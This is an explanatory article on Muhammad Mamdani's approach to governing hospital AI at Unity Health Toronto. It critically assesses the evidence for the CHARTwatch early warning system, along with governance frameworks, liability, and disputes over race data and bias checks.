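# Muhammad Mamdani on governance, bias and ethics in hospital AI

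## Who is Muhammad Mamdani, and what hospital AI has he run?

Muhammad Mamdani is a Canadian pharmacist and epidemiologist who built the artificial intelligence programme at Unity Health Toronto, a public hospital network that includes St. Michael's Hospital. He directs the Temerty Centre for AI Research and Education in Medicine (T-CAIREM) at the University of Toronto, and he is clinical lead for AI at Ontario Health, the provincial agency that coordinates Ontario's health services. In talks and interviews he argues about how hospitals should check AI tools, what patient data they may use and who answers for mistakes. Much of that argument draws on his experience with one tool, an early warning system named CHARTwatch. (He is not Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York.)

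### From pharmacy to AI

Mamdani's training is unusually mathematical for a pharmacist. His biography on the Ontario Institute for Cancer Research (OICR) website, *Muhammad Mamdani, PharmD, MA, MPH*, lists a doctorate in pharmacy from the University of Michigan, a master's in economics from Wayne State University with a concentration in econometric theory (the mathematics of statistical estimation in economics), and a master's in public health from Harvard with a concentration in quantitative methods. It credits him with more than 600 published studies.

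Mamdani was vice-president of data science and advanced analytics at Unity Health. He still had that title in July 2025, when he appeared on the Digital Health Canada podcast episode *Setting the Winning Conditions for AI-Powered Healthcare* (2025). He had left the job by January 2026, according to Mouzenian's profile in *Beyond the Algorithm*, which lists the Ontario Health post as current.

He traces his interest in AI to a frustration with clinical trials. He told Digital Health Canada that, as a student on the wards, he found that little of the textbook evidence applied to the patients he saw. He explains that a treatment's effect is easier to detect when the patients in a trial resemble one another, so researchers make the population "as homogenous as possible" and exclude a lot of people. Doctors then apply the average result from that narrow group to everybody else. He turned to pharmacoepidemiology,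 the study of how drugs perform across large populations, but encountered the biases of observational data. He then started a centre for randomized trials and found problems there too. AI appealed to him because a model can take in one patient's measurements at the moment of decision. According to Mouzenian, he imagined a computer that could use data from 100,000 patients to recommend what to do for the one in front of him.

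That wish combines two tasks, predicting what will happen to patients and choosing their treatment. His argument is strong for prediction, because a model trained on data from nearly every patient on a ward avoids the narrow entry rules of a trial. Choosing a treatment is harder, because hospital records show what happened to patients whose doctors had already chosen how to treat them. The sickest often get the most aggressive care, so a useful drug can look harmful. Randomization is meant to break this link between severity and treatment, and a larger database does not replace it. CHARTwatch only estimates which patients are in danger, and the staff decide how to treat them.

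### The Unity Health programme

The work began with a 2015 gift from the Li Ka Shing Foundation of Hong Kong, which Mamdani puts at 10 million Canadian dollars in Informerad's *Unity Health interview part 1 of 3*. It then took his team about three years to repair the hospital's data systems, partly because privacy and legal staff at first refused access. The group began as an ordinary research unit, but the chief executive, Tim Rutledge, and the hospital's executives later moved it into hospital operations. It sits within the information technology group but works independently.

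Mamdani described five teams to Informerad. Product managers find problems and lead each launch. Data engineers build the pipelines that carry information out of hospital systems, and data scientists build the models. Developers and designers turn the models into tools a nurse can use. A newer commercial team sells or shares the tools beyond Unity Health and looks for other funding. Projects are supposed to start from a problem that front-line staff want solved. Mamdani acknowledges that many projects fail and that somebody has to pay for them.

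Sources usually put the programme's output at "more than 50", but they differ on what they count. Mouzenian refers to AI-driven tools, while Mamdani spoke of "innovations" in 20Sense's *Dr. Muhammad Mamdani on AI as a Bridge to Better Care* (2024) and of "AI and analytics tools" to Informerad. The broader descriptions are probably more accurate, since the team also uses conventional statistics and optimization. Mouzenian reports that a system for assigning nurses to patients cut the work from three hours a day to under 15 minutes and the error rate from over 20% to under 5%. Another tool, ASIST-TBI, reads CT scans of head injuries in under two minutes and indicates whether the patient needs immediate surgery.

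### How CHARTwatch works

CHARTwatch went live in autumn 2020 on the general internal medicine ward at St. Michael's, a 78-bed unit with about 4,000 admissions a year. It is meant to spot patients who are likely to die or need intensive care, early enough for someone to act. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022), which Mamdani co-authored, describes how the system works.

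The inputs are age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate. Staff already enter all of these in the record, so the tool creates no new paperwork. Early versions also used medications and nurses' notes. The team dropped both after running the model on live data with its output hidden from staff (silent testing) and finding faulty database connections. Mouzenian's profile still lists nurses' notes among the inputs, which conflicts with the developers' account.

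The developers trained the model on admissions to the ward between April 2011 and December 2019. They divided each stay into six-hour windows and averaged the readings in each. Hospital data contain errors, including a body temperature of 6,932 °C, so the software trims extreme values. It fills gaps with the patient's last reading and records how old that reading is. A first model then gives each window a risk score, using a method that fits bending lines to the data instead of straight ones. A second, simpler model uses the current score, the score at the start of the stay and the change between them. The change matters as well as the latest reading, because a heart rate that has always been high means something different from one that has just risen. The team also tried more complex machine learning, including neural networks, and found it performed about the same.

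Every hour the software pulls fresh data and classifies each patient as low, medium or high risk. When a patient moves to high risk, it pages the patient's physician team and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Mamdani told 20Sense that the team then has to see the patient within two hours. A written care pathway sets out the response and also calls for staff to take vital signs every four hours. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that staff took vital signs this often after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022.

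Besides sending pages, the system shows physicians an hourly risk level on the list they use to divide up patients, and it emails charge nurses twice a day so that no single nurse ends up with several high-risk patients. The palliative care team receives a daily list of patients newly at high risk and asks their physicians whether a consultation would help. To keep staff from ignoring the alerts, the system sends no more alerts about a patient for 48 hours after each page. It sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day.

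The model's accuracy is useful but modest. It ranked patients who went on to die or enter intensive care above patients who did not in about 76% of paired comparisons. The high-risk group contained 57% of the patients who had one of those outcomes, and nearly all the rest had reached medium risk, which triggers no page. About one in four patients who triggered an alert went on to die or need intensive care. Amol Verma, the physician who led the clinical work, put it slightly higher, at one in three, on CMAJ's podcast episode *AI versus physicians*. He also described a four-month comparison in which a research assistant asked doctors and nurses each day which patients would deteriorate. An earlier version of the model did about as well as the clinicians overall and better at predicting transfers to intensive care. Combining the two sets of predictions caught 16% more deteriorating patients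 than the clinicians alone, with no increase in false alarms.

### Did it save lives?

Good prediction does not guarantee fewer deaths. The main evidence on deaths comes from Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (CMAJ), with Mamdani as last author. They compared non-palliative deaths in hospital among general medicine patients from November 2020 to June 2022, when alerts were on, with those from November 2016 to June 2020. The study was not randomized, so to make the two periods comparable, the researchers gave more weight to patients whose recorded characteristics could have placed them in either one. They also followed the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, which never received alerts, and retrospectively calculated what the model would have predicted there. The study included 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions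 to the comparison units.

| Comparison | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Comparison units, all patients | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| General medicine, high-risk patients | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Comparison units, high-risk patients | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |
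| Change in general medicine relative to comparison units | | | 0.79 (0.50–1.24) |

The well-known 26% fall in deaths comes from the relative risk of 0.74 in the first row. The absolute fall was half a percentage point, or one fewer death for every 200 admissions. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 45% fall to no change.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate CHARTwatch's effect from everything else that changed at the hospital over those years. The last row, which deserves more attention than it has had, compares the ward with units without alerts to remove the changes they all shared. The estimate shrinks only a little, to a 21% fall in deaths, but the interval now runs from a halving of deaths to a 24% increase. There were too few deaths for this stricter comparison to settle whether the tool worked, so the result is not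 evidence that it failed. In the high-risk rows, deaths fell where staff got alerts and stayed flat where they did not, as one would expect if the tool worked.

Even that comparison assumes that the wards would otherwise have changed in the same way, which the pandemic makes doubtful. General medicine provided most of the hospital's COVID-19 ward care. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe physical changes to the unit, patients moving elsewhere in the building and new clinical teams. The mortality study left out patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but the rest were still treated on a reorganized ward. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, also raised the pandemic, and the possibility that staff worked differently because they knew someone was watching. It calculated that different outcomes for seven patients would have erased the statistical significance. Its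 guest reviewer, Michael Page, directs AI commercialization at Unity Health, so the criticism came partly from inside the organization.

Another difficulty is that the study counted non-palliative deaths, while the intervention included a daily prompt to consider palliative care. If the prompt moved some dying patients into palliative care sooner, that might have been good care, but their deaths could have left the count without anyone living longer. The design also cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the care pathway, training and changed nursing assignments that came with it. Verma himself called the AI tool "just a little wedge" for standardizing care.

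No independent group appears to have repeated the study at another hospital. Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues published a second evaluation in *JAMIA Open* in 2025 (summarized in the trade article *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*), but it covers the same ward over the same period, so it is not a replication. It shows that staff recorded vital signs more often and prescribed more antibiotics after deployment, which could plausibly explain the fall in deaths. Among homeless patients, new orders recording their wishes about resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. Within individual patient groups, the researchers found no significant change in non-palliative deaths, all deaths or transfers to intensive care, though these groups are small.

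A stronger test is feasible, since NEJM Journal Watch reports on a randomized trial of a different machine-learning warning system, built on nurses' documentation. The trial randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. The death rate was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in those without, a difference of one death per 250 admissions. That result makes a benefit of the size reported at St. Michael's believable. It doesn't show that CHARTwatch works, because CHARTwatch uses other data and a different response, and Journal Watch says warning systems based on physiological measurements have a mixed record.

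Public accounts of the result make a stronger claim than the study, which reported an association. Unity Health Toronto's press release, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), claims cause and effect in its title. Temerty Medicine's *Canada’s AI health revolution is here. Is our health-care system ready?* (2026), a report on a panel where Mamdani spoke, describes the algorithm as contributing to the 26% reduction. In January 2024, eight months before the study was published, Mamdani had already told 20Sense that "our AI tool is actually saving lives". He also has a stake in the result as one of four co-inventors of CHARTwatch, which the start-up Signal1 later acquired. The SGEM notes, citing the study's disclosures, that the four may acquire minority interests in the company.

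The 26% figure now supports Mamdani's answer to critics who object that CHARTwatch lacks data on race. Mouzenian quotes him asking whether it is ethical to withhold a tool that saves lives "while we wait for perfect data". The question is fair, but it assumes that CHARTwatch saves lives, which his own team's study found only to be likely.

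## How does he want hospitals to review AI tools, and who is accountable for them?

Under Mamdani, Unity Health asked staff to say what an AI tool should achieve before anyone built it. He thinks hospitals need to do this because people disagree about what is valuable. He told Digital Health Canada that a European Commission committee had tried to define value in healthcare and concluded that no accepted definition existed. His team chose five things to measure instead.

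### From proposal to launch

Every project had to improve at least one of five measures. Three came from patients, who said they did not want to die, wanted to go home soon and never wanted to come back. The team measured these as deaths, length of stay and readmissions. Clinicians wanted less work, so staff effort became the fourth measure. Administrators wanted lower costs, which became the fifth.

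To propose a project, front-line staff filled in a form of about three pages. They explained what they planned to do, how well it had worked in published research and how much it would change the chosen measure. A team might promise to cut deaths by 10%. Where no research existed, Mamdani said, applicants still had to "make up a number" as their best guess.

Even an invented target is useful, because a team that has promised 10% fewer deaths cannot easily present a 2% fall as a success, or switch to length of stay when deaths do not change. The early discussion is also a chance to decide against using AI. Mamdani told Informerad that better processes or more resources would solve many hospital problems, and that others lack the data a model needs. A weakness of this approach is that a project has to improve only one measure. A tool that sends patients home too early could meet its target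 for length of stay while readmissions rise, and Mamdani mentions no rule against that.

Accepted projects went through six months to a year of joint development. The clinicians met the developers every two weeks, came to every meeting and led many of them. If the clinicians could not spare the time, the project did not go ahead. Mamdani calls this owning the tool together, and says it makes launches easier because staff have already fitted the tool to their work.

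That is a good way to get people to use a tool, but people who have spent a year building something are poorly placed to judge it. Ethics review and bias assessment should make the judgment more independent. Mouzenian lists both as steps at Unity Health but doesn't say who carries them out or whether they can block a project.

### What silent testing can show

The next step is silent testing, which took nine months for CHARTwatch, according to Mouzenian. During this testing, developers can compare each prediction with what happened to the patient afterwards and find faults that do not show up in historical data, such as CHARTwatch's bad database connections.

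The events CHARTwatch predicts are uncommon, so a test of a few weeks would give the developers very little to check. A nine-month test would cover roughly 3,000 patients on the ward, and about 60 of them would die at the ward's earlier death rate. Transfers to intensive care would add more cases.

Silent testing cannot show whether patients benefit, because staff never see the predictions and so cannot act on them. Once the alerts are on, staff may ignore them, arrive too late or have no treatment that helps. They may also pay less attention to patients the model rates as low risk. A tool can therefore pass a silent test and still fail to help patients, or even harm them. Measuring its effect on patients requires a comparison after launch. A hospital that wants a tool on several wards could switch it on in random order and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. Mamdani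 insists on evaluation, but he does not require this kind of launch.

### Monitoring and stopping

After launch, he wants hospitals to measure a tool's results and stop using it if it does not deliver what its team promised. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to deaths. At the same death rate, the ward would have about 84 deaths a year, and a 10% cut would mean about eight fewer. The yearly count often varies by nine or so in either direction by chance, so one year's figures could not show whether the tool had met its target. The CHARTwatch study used more than five years of admissions, and its result was still compatible with no effect. The rule works much better for staff effort, because a manager can see within weeks whether a tool like the nurse-assignment system is saving time.

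Accuracy is easier to track than deaths, but good care distorts it by preventing the outcomes the model predicted. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, and 25 of them would die or need intensive care if nobody acted. If staff prevent five of those outcomes, the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 25% to 20%. A hospital should therefore also watch for changes in its data and its patients rather than rely on one accuracy figure.

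Software can do some of this work. Signal1, which owns CHARTwatch, sells a platform that alerts a hospital when a model's performance drops below a set level, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *More hospitals and medical centres are creating AI governance models* (2025). The platform also records who built each model, when the hospital approved it and how it has performed since. Mara Lederman, the company's co-founder, says many hospitals don't know which models they are running, so even a simple list would be progress.

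However, a company that sells a tool should not be the only judge of whether it works. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026), a guide for hospital boards from the law firm Osler, recommends independent validation of high-risk clinical AI instead of reliance on a vendor's assurances. The same reasoning applies when a hospital evaluates its own inventions, especially if the inventors may profit from them.

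It is unclear how often Unity Health has used the stopping rule. Mamdani does not appear to have publicly described a tool that Unity Health launched and then withdrew for missing its target. Mouzenian does describe one accurate tool that the team never launched because patients were uncomfortable with it.

### The T-CAIREM framework and "pick one"

The Unity Health process suits tools that a hospital builds itself. In October 2026, T-CAIREM released a free Healthcare AI Governance Framework, co-written by Mamdani, that also applies to products a hospital buys. It covers a tool's evaluation, procurement, implementation, deployment, monitoring and retirement. Its scope includes medical imaging, automated note-taking, generative AI and autonomous systems.

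How much review a tool needs depends on its use. In T-CAIREM's example, a hospital that has approved a system for drafting clinical notes may need an entirely different assessment before using it to recommend treatment. This makes sense because a doctor who was in the room can correct a wrong note, but may find it harder to spot a wrong recommendation that sounds plausible. Approval also cannot be permanent, because a tool's performance can change with its software, its data or the way staff work.

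Abhishek Moturu, another co-author, says the framework differs from those that focus on ethical principles because it gives hospitals defined responsibilities, approval processes and tools for managing risk. In the Osler guide, for example, Watts and colleagues sort AI into four tiers of risk. The chief information or technology officer can approve a low-risk operational tool, such as one for scheduling. A senior medical officer must endorse clinical decision support, which would presumably include CHARTwatch, and the chief executive must approve it. Agentic AI, which carries out a series of tasks without a person starting each one, needs a board resolution in advance.

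Fifteen months before the release, Mamdani told Digital Health Canada that there were already enough frameworks and advised, "Pick one, make a move." He said hospitals had been discussing governance for decades and used the need to get it right as an excuse not to change.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) supports his point, citing a review of 35 governance frameworks and noting that working examples remain rare. Other organizations besides T-CAIREM also offer practical guidance. The Vector Institute's *A strategic blueprint for safe health AI implementation* presents a toolkit that covers planning through deployment, with cases from Ontario hospitals. The Government of British Columbia's *Responsible AI Policy Framework for the B.C. Health Sector* (2026) covers the life cycle of a system, risk management, accountability and incidents.

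Writing another framework is in some tension with Mamdani's advice but doesn't contradict it, because he was complaining about delay, and a hospital can adopt the T-CAIREM framework as quickly as any other. If all the Toronto hospitals that contributed to it use it, they will also find it easier to compare results and share reviews. The framework will have been worth releasing if hospitals use it to make decisions, but it is too recent to know whether they will.

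Frameworks also disagree about who decides whether to adopt a tool, which further weakens the advice to "pick one." Under the Osler model, the chief executive must approve a clinical tool. *Establishing organizational AI governance in healthcare* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian hospital system where an AI committee oversees tools but department heads decide whether to adopt them. A hospital that picks a framework is therefore also choosing who can refuse a tool, and it should make that choice deliberately.

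Canada's privacy commissioners and ombuds warn in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (FPT Privacy Regulators, 2026) that delaying protections, accountability and oversight at any stage of a system's life could have serious consequences for patients. This is a reason to adopt a framework quickly, but not to launch tools before the framework is working. Mamdani's comment on the release was more cautious than his 2025 remark. He said AI tools have "tremendous power to help humans, and harm them" and called for safeguards.

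### Who answers for a harmful decision?

When Mamdani says clinicians own a tool, he means they help design it and are accountable for its target. The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario uses the word similarly. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that the hospital gives every algorithm an owner, who must evaluate it and monitor its performance. Such ownership makes it less likely that a failing tool goes unnoticed, but it leaves open who is responsible when a patient is harmed.

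CHARTwatch shows the difference. It sends no page about patients at medium risk, and some of them die. Suppose a doctor sees a medium-risk rating, puts off a visit, and the patient dies. The doctor made the decision, but the hospital chose the risk level that triggers a page, and at another hospital a company might have supplied the software. The doctor may also have joined the ward years after the joint development ended, in which case they never owned the tool in Mamdani's sense.

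Mamdani does not appear to have said publicly how he would divide liability among doctor, hospital and supplier. CHARTwatch leaves treatment to the staff, which might suggest that he thinks clinicians remain responsible for it, but that is an inference from the tool's design.

*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* examined cases in which doctors sought advice from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which gives them legal support. The doctors worried about who would be responsible for AI errors, and the researchers found that existing case law gave limited guidance. Most of the cases involved family medicine and administrative tools such as AI scribes, which write notes from a recorded consultation, so they provide little evidence about hospital warning systems.

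Watts and colleagues expect the ordinary law of negligence to govern the first Canadian cases, which means a court would ask whether the people involved took reasonable care. If they are right, CHARTwatch's care pathway, with its two-hour limit, could matter a great deal. A team that ignored a page would have to explain why it broke its own hospital's rule. It is less clear how a court would treat a team that never received one.

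The duties of hospital boards are clearer. An Ontario regulation requires boards to monitor hospital activities for compliance with the law and the hospital's by-laws. Watts and colleagues argue that this duty already covers AI, although the regulation does not mention it. Directors must also act with the care of a reasonably prudent person, and a lack of AI expertise is no defence. They may rely in good faith on expert reports if they understand the subject well enough to supervise it. Courts tend to protect boards whose decisions turn out badly only if those decisions were informed. The guide therefore recommends that boards receive a report every six months and notice of serious incidents within 48 hours.

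This interpretation comes from lawyers who advise hospitals, and it draws partly on American cases that do not bind Ontario courts. The guide also leaves out the additional issues facing hospitals that develop their own AI, as Unity Health does. A board's duty to supervise does not determine whether an injured patient can win damages, or from whom.

Even so, Mamdani's process would help a board do its job. If every project starts with a numerical target, directors can ask what each tool was expected to achieve, what it has achieved and who decided to keep using it, even if they don't understand the model.

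### Hospitals without an AI team

Mamdani says of his attempt to spread the tools, "We failed at it." He told Digital Health Canada that his team emailed the code for one of them to about six hospitals and hoped they would use it. He realized that most hospitals did not have the staff to run it.

The code is only a small part of a working tool. A hospital that received CHARTwatch's code would still have to connect it to its own records, test it silently on its own patients, set up the pager alerts and agree on who responds to them. Unity Health had specialist teams for this work and had spent years repairing its data.

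Mamdani concluded that private companies should spread the tools, and Unity Health began working with start-ups. A company can supply the engineers that hospitals lack. But when a hospital buys a tool, the staff who will use it have not helped to build it, and Mamdani considers their involvement the most important feature. He also acknowledged to Informerad that hospitals find it hard to monitor tools made elsewhere or verify their effects.

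Ted Scott, a vice-president at Hamilton Health Sciences who appeared on the podcast with Mamdani, placed more emphasis on keeping skills inside the hospital. Scott regards AI as a core competency that a hospital should never fully outsource. He might pay an outside company to run the models, but he would keep privacy, security and many committed clinicians in-house. That seems the better division of labour for most hospitals, because they can manage without programmers but need somebody who can tell whether a tool is working and has the authority to switch it off.

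The large hospital system that Kim and colleagues studied shows how an organization with less AI experience can begin. It already had several tools running without common oversight. Monitoring and documentation were often missing, and nobody provided ethical oversight of AI in clinical care. Through interviews and workshops, staff designed a committee within the existing digital health structure, with clinical, technical, ethics and patient members, and called for a central inventory of tools. The first policies were deliberately simple, and the committee began refining them by trying them on real cases.

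None of this required a team that could build a tool like CHARTwatch, so a hospital can set up governance before it has that technical skill. But the study is limited evidence for Mamdani's approach, because it describes how a hospital system wrote its policies and does not show that care became safer. A large system also has the staff for a committee, which a small rural hospital may not.

Some small hospitals in Ontario still use paper records and could not run a tool like CHARTwatch at all, according to Watts and colleagues. The guide also cites American figures showing that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. It says small hospitals have the same duty to govern AI as large ones, though they can do it on a smaller scale. It advises hospitals with few resources to use shared services from Ontario Health and to "resist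 deploying AI they cannot govern safely". It also says a reasoned decision to wait is as defensible as a decision to go ahead, which is a useful correction to Mamdani's call to be bold.

The T-CAIREM framework may need adapting for small hospitals. It drew on advice from AI specialists abroad and from the 15 members of the Toronto Academic Health Science Network, which T-CAIREM lists as the University of Toronto and 14 affiliated hospital organizations. Those members also hope to develop or buy tools together through a group that the centre runs. Small hospitals could gain even more from a similar arrangement. One expert team could examine a product and negotiate the contract for all of them, then help each hospital run a silent test on its own patients. Each hospital would still need its own test because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another.

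Ontario Health would be an obvious place for such a team, but the team would need continuing funding. According to Temerty Medicine, the panel he joined in March 2026 noted that hospital budgets often assume one-time purchases, while AI needs continuing investment. A hospital with such a budget could buy a tool and then have no money to check whether it still works.

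## What does he say about bias, consent and what patients are told?

Mamdani wants AI tools to work equally well for different groups of patients, but he says hospitals often lack the data to check. Bresge (2024), in *How AI will – and won’t – change health care in 2024*, quotes him asking whether an algorithm performs as well for old patients as for young ones, for females as for males, and for people who are sick as for those who are not. Hospitals record age and sex, so they can compare those groups, but he said they do not have data on race or on all genders readily available.

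### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose 100 patients on a ward deteriorate, and a model flags 80 of them beforehand.

| Invented example | Patients who deteriorated | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 75 | 83% |
| Group B | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 80% |

A hospital that does not know its patients' groups sees only the bottom row. The 80% looks respectable, but the model misses half the patients in group B. Even a hospital with the group labels would struggle to interpret the result, because with only ten patients the true rate for group B could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

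Leaving race out of a model does not solve this. *Investigating Real-World Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) tested three formulas that doctors use to estimate risk, including one for liver disease. A single summary figure hid differences between groups, even for formulas that don't use sex or race. CHARTwatch uses age and sex but not race, so it could have the same problem.

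A hospital can also check a model's accuracy by race without using race as an input. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, describes a team that excluded race from its model to reduce bias and then reported the model's accuracy separately by race. Critics of CHARTwatch's missing race data have a stronger case for this kind of check than for adding race to the calculation.

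When hospitals do have the labels, a check can find real differences. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model*, Byrd and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial warning tool at eight hospitals in the American Midwest. Their measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, but Byrd and colleagues note that its maker, Epic, does not report performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. The result for patients who did not disclose their ethnicity is a warning for Canada, because people who decline to answer may be among those a tool serves worst. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the patients who do answer represent the rest.

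Such checks are uncommon. According to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, developers had not tested most of the warning scores now in use on important subgroups. In the palliative care review, 105 of the 121 studies did not mention equity and only eight reported on it fully. One of the eight was the CHARTwatch evaluation by Colacci and colleagues, so Mamdani's team has done more than most.

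His standard still needs a more exact definition, because a tool can perform "just as well" for two groups by one measure but not by another. Suppose a tool catches 60% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, whatever their age. If 100 of 1,000 older patients deteriorate, it produces 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 40% of its alerts are correct. If 20 of 1,000 younger patients deteriorate, it produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11% are correct. To close that gap, the tool would have to catch, or wrongly flag, a different share of each group. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants. For a warning system, it makes sense to start with sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients the tool catches, because a missed patient can die.

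### The dispute over race data

Mamdani told Digital Health Canada that not a single hospital in Canada collects race data well. He argued that society demands that hospitals make their algorithms fair but takes offence when they ask patients for their race, and said "you can't have it both ways." He put it more mildly to Mouzenian, saying that some people find the question offensive and others say it is unethical not to ask.

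The milder version is more accurate, but it weakens his conclusion. If different people hold the two views, nobody is being inconsistent, and even one person can consistently want a fair tool and not trust the hospital with a record of their race. He is right about the practical result, since a hospital cannot check a tool by race without knowing its patients' race. But refusals are only one possible reason for poor data, and Mamdani gave no figure for how many patients refuse. Data can also be poor because staff don't ask every patient in the same way or don't record the answers.

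The podcast's host, Katie Bryski, raised the point that people may be less comfortable handing over data if the health system has harmed their communities. Mamdani agreed and proposed education on both sides. Marginalized patients would learn how their data could make algorithms fairer, while hospitals, care providers and data teams would learn to respect those patients' needs, perhaps through "a special pathway" for their data. He called this a compromise that both sides would have to make.

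He did not say what the pathway would involve. A hospital might let only the people running subgroup checks see race data, and show the results to the communities concerned. The Government of British Columbia goes further for Indigenous patients. Under its framework, AI projects involving Indigenous communities should include consultation with them, and the province commits to working towards the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession of data. Giving a community some control answers Bryski's objection better than education does, because people who distrust hospitals after being harmed may already understand the benefits. Later in the episode, Bryski mentioned knowing many people who resist AI because they understand how it works.

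In the same conversation, Ted Scott took a firmer line on bias, saying it is "just not acceptable" to run an algorithm with known bias, even though health care accepts bias everywhere else. Mamdani replied, "Absolutely." But a hospital that never collects race data will never learn that a tool has a racial bias, so a rule against known bias would penalize only the hospitals that check for it. B.C. avoids this by requiring continuing tests to keep AI from perpetuating biases, including those based on race, gender, geography and socioeconomic status. Its hospitals will need some way to identify those groups, so they will face Mamdani's data problem too.

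Scott's rule is also too strict if every difference between groups counts as bias. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, want subgroup checks before a tool enters clinical work, even if its overall performance is good. But they say clinicians can take a difference into account and developers can use it to build a better model. For example, a hospital could warn staff not to be reassured by a low score in a group whose patients the model often misses. Switching the tool off would make more sense if staff could not correct for the problem.

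### Is it right to wait for better data?

Mamdani's question about withholding a life-saving tool until the data are perfect is a serious one, because patients can die during the delay. If CHARTwatch caused the entire fall in deaths that the 2024 study found, delaying it for a year on a ward with 4,000 admissions a year would lead to about 20 more deaths.

But a tool can reduce deaths overall while one group does slightly worse. In a hypothetical 10,000 admissions, 1,000 patients are from a minority group. Before the hospital adopts the tool, 189 patients in the majority and 21 in the minority die, which is 2.1% of each group. Afterwards, 137 and 23 die. Total deaths fall from 210 to 160, in line with the change at St. Michael's, but deaths in the minority rise by two. The hospital could not distinguish that increase from chance, and without group labels it would not see it.

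If the tool helps the minority, but less than it helps other patients, withholding it would deny everyone a benefit and help nobody. If it leaves the minority worse off than before, the hospital has a real case for waiting. CHARTwatch could cause such harm through staffing. Pou-Prom and colleagues explain that charge nurses use its ratings to match more experienced nurses with higher-risk patients. If the model underestimated one group's risk, that group's sickest patients could get less experienced nurses than they would have had without it.

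Mamdani's question also leaves out an obvious compromise, launching the tool while collecting the missing data. He already accepts delay for a good enough reason, since CHARTwatch spent nine months in silent testing. Critics don't need to ask for perfect data, only for enough to detect a serious harm. The risk of launching first is that nobody will feel any urgency to collect the data. CHARTwatch went live in 2020, and the evaluation published in 2025 still had no usable race data. A hospital that launches without a check should set a date for completing it.

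### What the partial checks found

In *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, Colacci and colleagues used the data they had to compare patients by age, sex, homelessness, and their neighbourhood's material resources and share of racialized residents or newcomers. CHARTwatch caught a broadly similar share of deteriorating patients in every group. It gave more false alarms among the oldest patients, but the researchers found no meaningful difference in false alarms by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood.

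These results are reassuring about sex and homelessness but much less informative about race, because a neighbourhood's racial makeup is an imprecise substitute for a patient's own race. Suppose a model catches 80% of deteriorating white patients and 60% of racialized ones. It would catch 76% overall in an area where 20% of patients are racialized, and 68% in an area where 60% are. The gap of 20 percentage points between patients becomes a gap of eight between neighbourhoods, which a study with few deaths could easily miss. The researchers also had too few cases to examine combinations, such as older women from poorer areas, and no reliable data on language or gender identity.

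Even with race data, some bias could go undetected. CHARTwatch predicts transfers to intensive care as well as deaths, and doctors decide who gets transferred. If they transferred one group's patients less readily, the model could learn to rate those patients as lower risk, and it would still appear accurate when checked against the same records. Deaths are more trustworthy for this check, but there are fewer of them.

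Care can also differ between groups even when the predictions do not. After CHARTwatch went live, steroid prescriptions rose among men and among residents of areas with more resources or fewer racialized people and newcomers. Staff may have responded differently to the same alert, or the pattern may be chance, since a rise can be statistically clear in one group and not in another. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no data on how clinicians used the alerts.

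The large rise in resuscitation orders for homeless patients is similarly hard to interpret. Doctors may finally have been having conversations that these patients had been missing, which would be good news, or staff may have been quicker to suggest limits on treatment to homeless people than to others, which would be troubling. Asking the patients might settle which explanation is right, but counting the orders cannot.

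### The algorithm that Unity Health never switched on

Patients' views did stop the hospital from using another tool. Mouzenian describes an algorithm that Mamdani's team designed to identify structurally vulnerable people who inject drugs and are at high risk of death. It was more than 80% accurate, but in interviews, patients said they were uncomfortable with being flagged without their consent and worried about the stigma of addiction. The hospital has never used it, according to Mouzenian, who does not quote Mamdani on the decision.

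An algorithm that is 80% accurate could still mislabel many patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients inject drugs, and the algorithm is right about 80% of those who do and 80% of those who don't. It would correctly flag 40 people and wrongly flag 190.

A correct label can also harm patients. *Natural Language Processing for Identification of Hospitalized People Who Use Drugs*, a study of software that searches medical records for signs of drug use, warns that a record of drug use can lead to discrimination and threaten a person's job, housing and ability to care for family. The study still supports identifying these patients, because a hospital stay is a chance to offer them good, nonjudgmental care. It recommends strict rules that limit the use of the findings to improving care, and involving people who have had a substance use disorder.

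Mamdani's argument about saving lives also applies to this tool, since the people it was meant to identify were at high risk of death. Nobody had shown that it would save them, but the same was true of CHARTwatch before its launch. His team evidently does not think the chance of saving lives outweighs every objection.

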